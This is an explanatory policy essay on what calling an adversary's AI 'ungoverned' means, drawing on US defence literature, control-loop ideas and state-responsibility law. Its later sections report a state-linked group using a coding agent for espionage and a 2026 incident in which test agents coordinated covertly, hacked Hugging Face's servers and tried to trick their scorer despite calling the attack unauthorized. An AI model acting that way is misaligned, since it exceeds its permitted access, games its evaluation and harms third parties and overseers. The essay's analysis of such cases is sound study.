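# AI as an "ungoverned" adversary: what the term means and whether export controls, norms or verification can constrain AI-enabled states

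## Background: AI systems, state actors and the word "ungoverned"

To call an opponent's artificial intelligence (AI) "ungoverned" is to claim that no rule or authority restrains it. The term has no settled definition, and a speaker may mean a system that nobody controls, a system that a rival government controls, or a government that refuses limits on what it does with AI. A policy that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for another. A government's main instruments for restraining a rival's AI are export controls, norms on military AI, and verification. How well they can work depends partly on how AI systems are built and partly on what "ungoverned" means. The word was used in security policy before the present wave of AI.

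### How AI systems are built and run

*Code Command and Conflict* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines AI for defence purposes broadly, as digital or physical systems that do what normally takes human intelligence, such as perceiving, reasoning and deciding, with varying degrees of autonomy. The definition covers both the image recognition on a drone and the large language models behind chatbots. Much of the argument over control concerns large general-purpose models, because a single one can write software, summarise intercepted messages or help to plan a cyber attack.

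A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text and has it predict the next word. A program measures how wrong each prediction was and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of predictions, the weights settle. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, which can include refusing dangerous requests. To run the model, a user puts a question through the same function with the weights held fixed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

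Producing a model's weights takes far more compute (computing work) than running one copy of the finished model. Engineers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One advanced AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would need about 475 years for that, and 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. The finished model needs only about 2 FLOP per weight to produce a token, and one server with a handful of these chips can run it. Running thousands of copies at once again takes a large number of chips.

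Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so every request passes through a machine they control. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, run on suitable hardware and alter, for example by training away the refusals that the developer put in.

An AI-enabled state actor is a state body, or a group working for a state, that uses AI in military, intelligence or cyber operations. American writers' usual example is China's People's Liberation Army. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that advocates tighter limits on China's access to American technology, describes the army as racing to build AI into its weapons platforms, command and control systems, and training. Other countries are doing this too. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that world military spending on AI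 doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. An adversary is an actor whose aims conflict with one's own and who adapts to what one does. This adaptation matters for any attempt at restraint because an adversary who loses one source of chips or models will look for another.

### Where a system can be constrained

Someone can try to restrain an AI system at four points: the chips, the weights, access to the model, and its use.

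Chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in buildings that draw a great deal of power, so an outsider has some hope of counting them. A model's weights are a file. The developer can guard it against theft or decline to publish it, but nobody can recall a copy once it is out. The developer can control access only while it keeps the weights to itself. It can then check who its customers are, block certain requests and close accounts. Even so, a customer can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a method called distillation, which passes on some of the first model's abilities without the customer obtaining its weights.

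Use is what an operator does with the system, such as translating documents, choosing targets or breaking into a network. Commanders' orders, national laws and the laws of war apply directly to use, but it is also what outsiders can see least. The same model on the same servers can switch from translation to targeting within a day.

Each policy instrument suits some of these points better than others. An export control is a law that forbids, or requires a licence for, the transfer of listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations, users or uses. It suits chips best because they are physical goods that cross borders, though legislators can extend it to weights and access. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding, and norms on military AI mostly concern use. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another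 is keeping it. It can in principle apply to any of the four points, but its chances of success vary widely, because inspectors can count machines in a hall far more easily than they can prove that a file does not exist.

### "Ungoverned areas" in US policy after 2001

The word "ungoverned" entered American defence planning as a description of territory. In *The National Defense Strategy of The United States of America* (2005), the US Department of Defense contrasted the aggressive great powers of the twentieth century with a new source of danger, "relatively weak states and ungoverned areas". Drawing on the attacks of 11 September 2001, the department argued that terrorists, criminals and insurgents would find sanctuary where no government exercised effective control, and that globalisation and weapons of mass destruction meant the harm would not stay local.

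Analysts then tried to make the idea usable. RAND (2007), a research organisation with long ties to the US military, announced a study called *Ungoverned Territories* and quoted its lead author, Angel Rabasa, on areas where central authority is "weak or non-existent". *Thoughts on the Nature and Consequences of Ungoverned Spaces* (Taylor, 2016) explains that the study assessed eight regions on two separate dimensions. The regions included the Pakistan–Afghanistan border and the border between Guatemala and the Mexican state of Chiapas. The first dimension was ungovernability, which covered how far the state reached into society, whether it held a monopoly of force, whether it controlled its borders, and how open the area was to outside intervention. The second was how well the region suited terrorists, which depended on infrastructure, sources of income, a favourable population and the chance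 to stay unseen. A region could be highly ungovernable and still be of little use to a terrorist group.

The fullest official definition came from the Pentagon's policy office in January 2008. *Ungoverned Areas and Threats from Safe Havens* (Lamb, 2008) defined an ungoverned area as a place where the central government is "unable or unwilling" to control the territory, govern it effectively or influence its people, and where no provincial, local, tribal or autonomous government fully or effectively governs either. It listed inadequate capacity, insufficient political will, gaps in legitimacy, conflict and restrictive norms of behaviour as causes. Lamb offered this as a working definition for use across agencies, not as a replacement for any agency's formal one.

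Lamb used "ungoverned" broadly, to include areas that were under-governed, misgoverned, contested or merely exploitable, and he found such areas in Western democracies as well as in poor countries. His two classic cases of a complete safe haven were Somalia, which had no functioning central government, and Afghanistan under the Taliban, whose government sheltered al-Qaeda as a matter of policy. He concluded in his first finding that few places are truly ungoverned and that the threats in question come from the way a place is governed. He also allowed for "virtual" havens, communication networks that nobody has the capacity or the will to police, which is the closest this literature came to calling a technology ungoverned.

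The Department of Defense used other terms for hostile states. Its *National Defense Strategy* (2008) discussed ungoverned areas in a passage on insurgents and other armed groups, and dealt separately with "rogue states" such as Iran and North Korea and with China as a possible competitor. The 2005 strategy used "problem states" for regimes that disregard international law and break agreements, which is close to what somebody might mean today by calling a rival's AI ungoverned. It also warned that large, capable states might become "increasingly ungovernable", but this referred to internal breakdown. In these documents, an ungoverned area was one where a state had too little control, which does not describe a rival government that runs its own military AI.

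### The critique of the term

Scholars objected to the label almost as soon as it was established. *Ungoverned Spaces*, a volume edited by Clunan and Trinkunas (2010), collected cases ranging from Pakistani Waziristan, where tribes and clans hold authority, to insurgent regions of Colombia, the internet and global finance. In a review, Dimić (2011) summarised the book's argument that these places have rules and people who enforce them, which security scholars miss because they look only for state institutions. The book's preferred term is "alternatively governed spaces". Clunan (2011), in *State, Power, Anarchism*, added that such spaces have existed for as long as states have, and that states help to produce them.

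On this view, calling a place "ungoverned" is a judgement about how it is ruled, though the word appears to mean that no one rules it. *Ungoverned Space, Fragile States, and Global Threats* (Diggins, 2011) quotes Clunan as calling the label a "normative judgement on the type of governance". Jennifer Keister reached much the same conclusion in *The Illusion of Chaos*, a policy analysis she wrote as a visiting fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to the institute's summary, she argues that "ungoverned" is a misnomer because subnational authorities rule these areas, and that governments leave them alone because taking them over would cost a lot and bring in little.

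Keister warns that officials who mistakenly see a vacuum of authority will try to fill it, usually by helping the central government move in, and may upset the local arrangements that were keeping the peace. Taylor goes further, arguing that poor central government is usually what made the population ungovernable, which makes more central government a questionable remedy. He adds that "ungoverned" is a relative term, and that even the official definitions don't specify who decides which authority counts or how to measure control.

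The critics have not shown that the places are harmless. Clunan criticises the anthropologist James Scott for romanticising people who live outside the state, and points to armed groups that rape in Congo and enslave children in Uganda. Dimić finds the case for rethinking the term convincing but complains that the book does not specify when an alternatively governed space becomes a security threat. Lamb, the Pentagon's own author, had already conceded much of the argument by calling "ungoverned area" an imperfect but convenient umbrella term. The critics' remaining objection, narrower but useful, is that the word hides who is in charge, which anyone choosing a remedy needs to know first.

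How well this critique applies to AI depends on the case. It applies almost unchanged to a rival's military AI, because a ministry or an army decides what that system may do. An outsider who calls it ungoverned is objecting to the rules or to the rulers. The critique fits leaked model weights less well. People who live in a mountain valley develop rules because they have to get along, and nothing similar happens with a file. Each person who runs a copy directs that copy, but there may be no authority over all of them.

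### "Ungoverned AI" today

In corporate security, "ungoverned" has a plainer meaning. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* uses "ungoverned systems" for AI that organisations rushed to adopt without putting security and governance in place. VentureBeat (2025) explains the related term "shadow AI" as employees' use of AI tools without authorisation. Here the governing authority is the firm, which could quickly supply what is missing, such as a policy on which tools staff may use or a control on who can log in to them.

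The claim attached to the word "ungoverned" is that such systems are "more likely to be breached" and cost more when they are. According to VentureBeat, the research drew on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Thirteen per cent of these organisations reported a security incident involving AI, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. IBM (2025) reports that 60 per cent of AI-related incidents compromised data and 31 per cent disrupted operations. These figures suggest carelessness, but they do not by themselves show that ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached, because that would require knowing how many firms without an AI incident lacked the same controls. The evidence on cost is also weaker than the headlines suggest. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $4.63 million against a global average of $4.44 million, a difference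 of about 4 per cent, although VentureBeat gives it as nearly 16 per cent.

There appears to be no standard official or academic definition of "ungoverned" as applied to a rival state's AI. It is also unclear whether people who use the word this way took it from the literature on territory, from corporate security, or from neither. The older uses are clearer about which authority is missing. The Pentagon meant a state that could police its own land, and IBM means a company that could write its own policy. When the word is applied to a rival's AI, the missing authority could be the rival's government, an international body or the speaker's own side.

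## What makes an AI system ungoverned

An AI system is ungoverned if a specified authority cannot effectively constrain it in a specified respect. Calling a system ungoverned is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says which authority they mean, what that authority should be constraining, and whether the constraint works or exists only on paper.

Loosely defined terms have already held up talks on AI and national security. Brookings, a Washington research institution, co-hosts an unofficial dialogue on the subject between American and Chinese experts. It reports that participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions of key terms, which limited how precisely each side could understand the other (Brookings, 2025). The two teams ended up writing a glossary together.

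### The three questions

Five authorities come up in arguments about military AI. The developer made the model and the operator runs it. The home state is the government with power over the operator. Other states include the countries the operator threatens and the developer's country, if that is not the home state. International law consists of treaties and customary rules, which mostly bind states.

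Two Chinese descriptions of AI show why anyone who calls it ungoverned has to say which kind of governance is missing. In a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian, a Chinese delegate to the same dialogue as Sisson, writes of "governance anarchy" because no binding treaty or authoritative institution covers AI worldwide. *AI's unbound sprint demands governance with purpose*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, praises China's domestic AI rules as among the most comprehensive in the world and accuses the United States of racing ahead without guardrails. The two accounts are compatible because Xiao is writing about international governance, while the commentary is about what individual countries do at home.

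The second question matters because an authority may try to constrain a system's development, possession, transfer or use, and a rule that covers one of these may not cover the others. A ban on selling a model abroad restricts its transfer but not what the seller's own government does with it. Similarly, a country could enforce all the domestic rules on the newspaper's list, which cover data, generative AI services and AI in general, without restricting its army's use of AI. With five authorities and four things to constrain, "this system is ungoverned" could mean any of 20 different claims, some of them true and some false of the same system.

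A constraint can work without stopping every breach, just as laws against theft still govern shops where people steal. But the authority enforcing it must be able to find out what is happening, decide what to do and do it in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and shows how a failure in any of the three can cause someone to lose control. For example, sensing fails when no inspector checks whether a ban is being followed, and intervention fails when a ministry learns of a violation by a foreign company it has no power over.

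Timing matters most for weapons. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires". In its example, an officer suspends an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments. The screen confirms the order, but other software to which the system had delegated work keeps issuing changes through another service, so the shipments still move.

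Constraints that exist only on paper are easy to mistake for ones that work. Sun Chenghao, another of Sisson's respondents, observes that in many systems that nominally keep a person in the decision, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval or "symbolic oversight". Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, make a similar complaint about the label "human-in-the-loop". A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target, may switch between modes in which a human authorises the strike and modes in which the AI carries it out, and the label does not indicate which mode is running.

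The definition depends on what an authority can do, not what it has chosen to do. A government that could forbid its army to pick targets with AI but decides not to is permissive, but it still governs the system because the army would obey if it changed its mind. The Pentagon's definition of ungoverned areas covered both places where a government was unable to exercise control and places where it was unwilling to. For AI it is better to separate the two cases, because a government that has lost control of a system may welcome technical help, while one that refuses limits will not.

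### Five terms that people confuse with it

An *uncontrolled* system is one that nobody, including its operator, can reliably direct, change or switch off. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly describes loss of control as the danger that people can no longer reliably steer, change or turn off a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An army's targeting system that follows every order is under control by either definition, yet a foreign government may have no means of constraining it. Conversely, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) may ignore its operators for an hour, so that they lose control of its use, while the state still governs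 development and has full power to forbid the company to train a successor.

Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* treats two problems as a single crisis: malevolent people who use AI to build weapons, and models that deceive their makers and try to go rogue. Making models more obedient would help with the second problem but worsen the first, because there the model is doing what its user wants.

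An AI system is unregulated if no binding legal rule covers it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy AI. Their claim is about rules specific to AI, since the general laws of war still apply to whoever uses the weapon. An unregulated system can still be tightly governed. For example, a company may keep a model on its own servers, screen its customers and close suspicious accounts without any legal duty to do so. A regulated system can also be ungoverned, for example if a country makes it a crime to use an open-weight model for hacking but its police have no way to discover who is running a copy.

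*Misaligned.* A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that alignment is always to a particular party, whose intended objectives the system pursues. A strike-planning model that does exactly what its military builders wanted is aligned with them, even though the people on its target list have no say over it. A misaligned model can still be governed if it runs on an isolated machine whose owner can cut the power, but it is uncertain how long that control would last. The same paper notes that researchers disagree about whether any safety measures would suffice for highly capable systems, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls reliable alignment an open scientific problem.

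An ungoverned AI system may be unaccountable, meaning that nobody has to answer for what it does. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out political scientist Mark Bovens's widely used definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies this definition to AI and finds that in too many cases nobody can question today's systems, let alone sanction them. The actor can be someone other than the machine, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) includes corporate officers and government buyers who did not directly cause the harm.

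Like "ungoverned", "accountable" is clear only when we specify who answers to whom. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) connects the two ideas most closely, by counting limitation of power among the conditions for accountability. The ideas still differ, because answering for an act afterwards is different from being able to prevent it. After agents at the AI company OpenAI broke out of a test, The National Interest (2026) argued that people had lowered the model's safety limits, designed the test environment and supplied a tool that reached the internet, and that others could review each of those decisions. On that view, the company is accountable for agents it failed to contain. A secret military model is the opposite case, because its commanders may restrain it closely while no court, parliament or victim can question them about it.

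Developers train many models to decline dangerous requests, but a model without this training can still be governed. An army, for example, has practical reasons to want a model that will discuss weapons, and it can use orders, passwords and logs to limit who uses the model and for what. Refusals can also be removed, since an open-weight model that declines dangerous requests at release may stop declining them after someone retrains it. Goldstein worries that a foreign rival could disable the guardrails in American models. The danger is greatest when the rival has the weights. If the model runs only on a company's own servers, the rival would have to trick the model or get past filters it cannot rewrite.

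### Five constructed cases

The definition should make it clear whether a particular system is governed. The table below applies it to five invented cases and considers only how each system is used. "Paper only" means that a rule exists but the authority has no reliable way to make the operator follow it, which counts as ungoverned.

In the first case, a hacking group that takes direction from its government pays for a foreign company's hosted model under false names. In the second, an army downloads a foreign company's open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. In the third, a private contractor builds a drone that chooses its targets with an onboard model and has no radio link after launch. In the fourth, a laboratory is testing an agent on a set task when the agent starts breaking into outside computers. In the fifth, an army's own laboratory builds a model and keeps it on a closed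 network. The army logs every use, requires two officers to approve each task, and lets no outsider inspect anything.

| Case | Developer | Operator | Home state | Other states | International law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked group, foreign hosted model | Partly governed: can close the accounts it detects | Governed | Governed, as long as the group obeys | Partly governed: the company's government can order it to cut off access | Paper only: victims must first prove the link to the state |
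| Army, open-weight model on its own machines | Ungoverned | Governed | Governed | Ungoverned | Paper only, unless the home state enforces it |
| Drone with an onboard targeting model | Ungoverned after delivery | Governed until launch, ungoverned after it | Governed until launch, ungoverned after it | Ungoverned | Paper only, unless the home state enforces it |
| Laboratory agent outside its authorised scope | Ungoverned until the laboratory stops it | The same, since the laboratory is also the operator | Partly governed: can punish the company and order changes afterwards | Partly governed, if the company does business there | Ungoverned: few rules reach a private company's software |
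| Closed military model under strict command | Governed | Governed | Governed | Ungoverned | Paper only: no outsider can check |

The hosted model is the only one of the five that a private company can still switch off for an adversary. How useful that is depends on whether the company spots the adversary. Goldstein reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese start-ups of holding over 16 million conversations with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The start-ups were businesses rather than hackers, and the figures are Anthropic's own, but they suggest how much use can get through before anyone closes the accounts. This is why the term "partly" applies to the hosted model.

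The developer of the open-weight model gave up that power by publishing the weights. Its licence may forbid military use, but it can't see what the army is doing or switch the model off. Some verdicts in this row would change if the question were different. For example, other states cannot constrain the army's use of the model, but they may have some control over the chips it needs to run thousands of copies.

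Whether the drone counts as governed changes at launch. Until then, commanders decide where and when it flies, and their government can require tests. Afterwards nobody can call it back, and whether it behaves as intended depends on how closely the tests resembled the battlefield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a targeting model trained on forest scenes could misidentify vehicles in a desert. The enemy can jam the drone or shoot it down, but these defences only limit the damage and give the enemy no authority over how the operator uses the next drone.

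Whether a laboratory agent counts as ungoverned depends largely on how bad the failure is. The Eurasia Review article distinguishes three kinds of failure: an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene, and a system that no one can bring back under control. If a laboratory shuts its agent down within the hour, the failure is only an unauthorised action. The laboratory may still be unable to promise that the next test will go better. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. The home state is slower to respond than the laboratory because it usually learns of the break-out from the laboratory.

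The closed military model is fully governed by its owner, but no other state governs it. It is controlled and, as far as anyone inside the army can tell, aligned. A general can be right to call it the best-governed system in the country, meaning that it answers to his chain of command, even if a foreign minister is also right to call it ungoverned because other states can't constrain it.

### Whether a rival's internal rules matter to outsiders

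A government within range of that general's missiles may consider most of the table irrelevant, because a weapon that follows orders kills as surely as a faulty one. The rival writes its own rules, lets nobody check them, and can suspend them in secret on the first day of a war. Strict command may even increase the danger to the other side, because a well-tested system that follows orders is a better weapon. Experience gives this view some support. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which argues for negotiation, concedes that Beijing has complied poorly with earlier commitments to Washington, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity.

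The objection is right about deliberate attacks. A defence ministry deciding how many interceptors to buy should not be reassured by the other side's approval procedures. But states can also start fighting by mistake. Sisson lists technical failures and accidental or unauthorised uses, as well as intentional ones, among the possible triggers of an AI-powered military crisis. A rival's internal rules affect how often the unintended triggers occur.

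During the Cold War, according to CNAS (2022), people using their own judgement narrowly averted disaster in some of the most dangerous malfunctions of nuclear warning systems. An officer who doubts his own side's alarm protects the country he would otherwise have helped to attack. The same analysis found that nuclear command in both the United States and China still required a human decision, while shipboard defence systems that might be involved in a naval confrontation did not. A rival also has selfish reasons to avoid accidents. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* warns that AI's self-accelerating development could take it beyond human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). That would be a problem for Beijing regardless of its view of Washington.

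Internal rules also affect what happens after something goes wrong. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert warns that an AI system could start a war that nobody wants. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how one might begin when an armed system patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the system's owner requires a person to confirm before it fires, the incident may end with the warning shots. The weapon need not malfunction, since CNAS (2021) reports that both Chinese and American scholars fear that AI could speed up combat until people can't keep pace. Strict command also has a drawback, because if everyone knows that a rival's system never fires without orders, they are less likely to believe that a shot from it was an accident.

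Negotiation depends more directly on internal rules, because a government that cannot constrain its own systems cannot make credible promises about them. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but that commitment is meaningful only if each country's forces follow orders. In its case for talks, CNAS argues that US diplomats can speak with authority about what US forces will and will not do because the United States already has a policy on military AI. It also expects an exchange of views to help each side tell accidents from intended uses, such as when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's.

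A rival's internal rules matter to outsiders only if the rules work, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do. Sun says that a state must be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it. Colin Kahl, Sisson's American respondent, suggests that the two countries exchange their testing principles and descriptions of how they document the process, but not code. Each side would learn more than it knows now, but it would still be relying on the rival's own account of its tests.

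## Whether the adversary is the AI system or the state behind it

Comparing a rival's internal rules with one's own assumes the rival is a government. In July 2026, however, AI agents belonging to one American company broke into another company's servers with no hostile government involved. The victim of an intrusion can't threaten, protest or negotiate until it knows whether a state, a company or no one intended the intrusion.

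### What an adversary must be able to do

An adversary has aims that conflict with its opponent's and adapts to what the opponent does, so a flood isn't one. A chess program arguably is, because it steers towards a win that its opponent wants to prevent and responds to every move. (An aim here is only an outcome that a system steers towards, and doesn't imply feelings.) But much of security policy also depends on the adversary being able to respond to threats and offers, which a chess program can't do.

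In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into denial, punishment and inducement. Denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, and requires only that the other side stop doing what fails. Punishment works only if the other side understands the threat, believes it and has something to lose. Inducement offers a reward for leaving things as they are, so the other side must value the reward and expect to receive it. A government can meet all these conditions, but it is less clear whether an AI system can.

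### RAND's five problems and the instrument view

In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND made a case for counting AI systems among the possible adversaries. Mitre presented the argument to a US Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre treats AGI as plausible but uncertain.

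The first of the five problems is "wonder weapons", such as a cyber strike that leaves the victim unable to strike back. "Systemic shifts" are slower changes in the balance of power, which favour the countries that adopt AGI best, not necessarily the one that invents it. "Empowered nonexperts" are people who use an AI system's guidance to make a dangerous weapon. "Artificial entities" are AI systems autonomous enough to count as independent actors, which might escape their makers' control and resist being turned off. "Instability" comes from the race to develop AGI, because a government that believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to win may attack first.

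People or governments choose to do the harm in four of these problems, and only the artificial entities would be adversaries in their own right. Mitre doesn't claim that such entities exist, although he told RAND in an interview that generative AI has "its own agency". NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) also records his more practical point that a remedy for one problem can aggravate another. For example, a moratorium on development would reduce the danger of a rogue AI but could let China or another country get ahead and weaponize the technology.

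The opposing view is that an AI system is always someone's instrument, so the adversaries are the people using it. Somebody trained the system, pays for its computers and gave it a task. James Fearon comes close to this position in the volume that includes Mueller's chapter. He expects nuclear deterrence between the great powers to survive AGI, and sees the main danger in individuals and groups who could use it to make weapons of mass destruction or subvert societies.

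The advantage of the instrument view is that owners cannot escape responsibility by blaming their machines. Its weakness is the assumption that an instrument either does what its owner wants or fails to work. If a system carries out a plan its owner never had, we cannot predict its next action from knowing who owns it. The two views therefore disagree most about systems that act against their owners' wishes.

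### GTG-1002: a state-linked group with a company's model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

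Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the step from surveying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes deciding whether to attack.

The operators intended to spy, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model had an aim of its own. It departed from their wishes only by being unreliable. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That describes how the group divided the work between people and the model, and the case still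 fits the instrument view well.

Anthropic, a company rather than a government or court, linked the group to the Chinese state with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). It banned the accounts and informed the authorities and the affected organisations. Anthropic's report doesn't identify a sponsoring ministry, lay out the evidence for the link, or include technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own. The estimate of the model's share of the work is also hard to check, since the company inferred it from the speed and volume of requests and could see only what the group did with Claude.

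### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and admitted this publicly a day later.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on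 an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In its later account, OpenAI gave both motives and added that the agents had misunderstood the scorer. They expected a check that OpenAI's version didn't perform, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

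The agents' written reasoning does not support the claim in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which appeared in late July, a month before the reasoning was published. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before concluding that the goal came first, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical. Some refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

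OpenAI accepted responsibility and said the incident should never have happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how much this mattered.

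CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. This gives the instrument view some support even here, because the owner's choices greatly affected what the system did.

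Outsiders know this much because OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues investigate at the company for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment and stated that no undisclosed redaction affected their conclusions. But they didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its own report, so the company's explanation of why it missed the warnings has had less outside scrutiny than the agents' behaviour.

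### Whether the agents were adversaries

For Hugging Face's security staff, the agents behaved like adversaries. The agents had aims that conflicted with the company's interests, and they adapted to obstacles. For example, on the evening of 8 July, newly launched agents set up another message board just after OpenAI had rebuilt the service that earlier agents had used to exchange messages.

The agents also responded to one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval and a six-minute deadline. This suggests that messages can influence an agent, but also that it couldn't be relied on to keep an agreement, since the next message might change its behaviour again.

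Hugging Face had little to threaten the agents with or offer them, because they were working for a test score that only OpenAI controlled. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. That reward is an inducement in Mueller's sense, but only the developer can provide it.

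Denial needs no such influence over rewards, and it may have worked against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in attacks partly to the lack of useful results and partly to many of the agents' runs having ended. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, which makes them less independent than the artificial entities Mitre has in mind. A network defender could sensibly treat them as an adversary, but a diplomat would have had to speak to OpenAI.

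### When a state answers for an intrusion

Under international law, a state may be responsible for what an AI system does, but the system itself cannot be. The standard rules on this are the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts regard much of their content as customary law.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its ministries, army and intelligence services, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. A private person's conduct is not normally the state's, but it becomes so if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

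Courts have disagreed about how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contra rebels merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them. Responsibility required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups in 1999, but the International Court kept to its own test in 2007.

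Anthropic's description of GTG-1002 as "state-sponsored" therefore does not settle whether a state is legally responsible for the group's conduct. A ministry would be responsible for the break-ins if it instructed the group to break into particular companies, but probably not if it only gave the group general funding or bought stolen files afterwards. Responsibility also requires a breach of an international obligation, and governments disagree about whether spying inside a foreign network is a breach by itself.

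If nobody can attribute an intrusion to a state, the state may still have a duty of due diligence. The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

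Under the principle of due diligence, a government that learns of an attack from its territory should do what it reasonably can to stop it, but failure alone doesn't breach the duty. A group of government experts at the UN included a similar expectation among its voluntary norms for cyber operations in 2015, and states still disagree about whether it is also legally binding. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, treats the duty as binding but finds no duty to monitor networks for attacks that a government doesn't know about.

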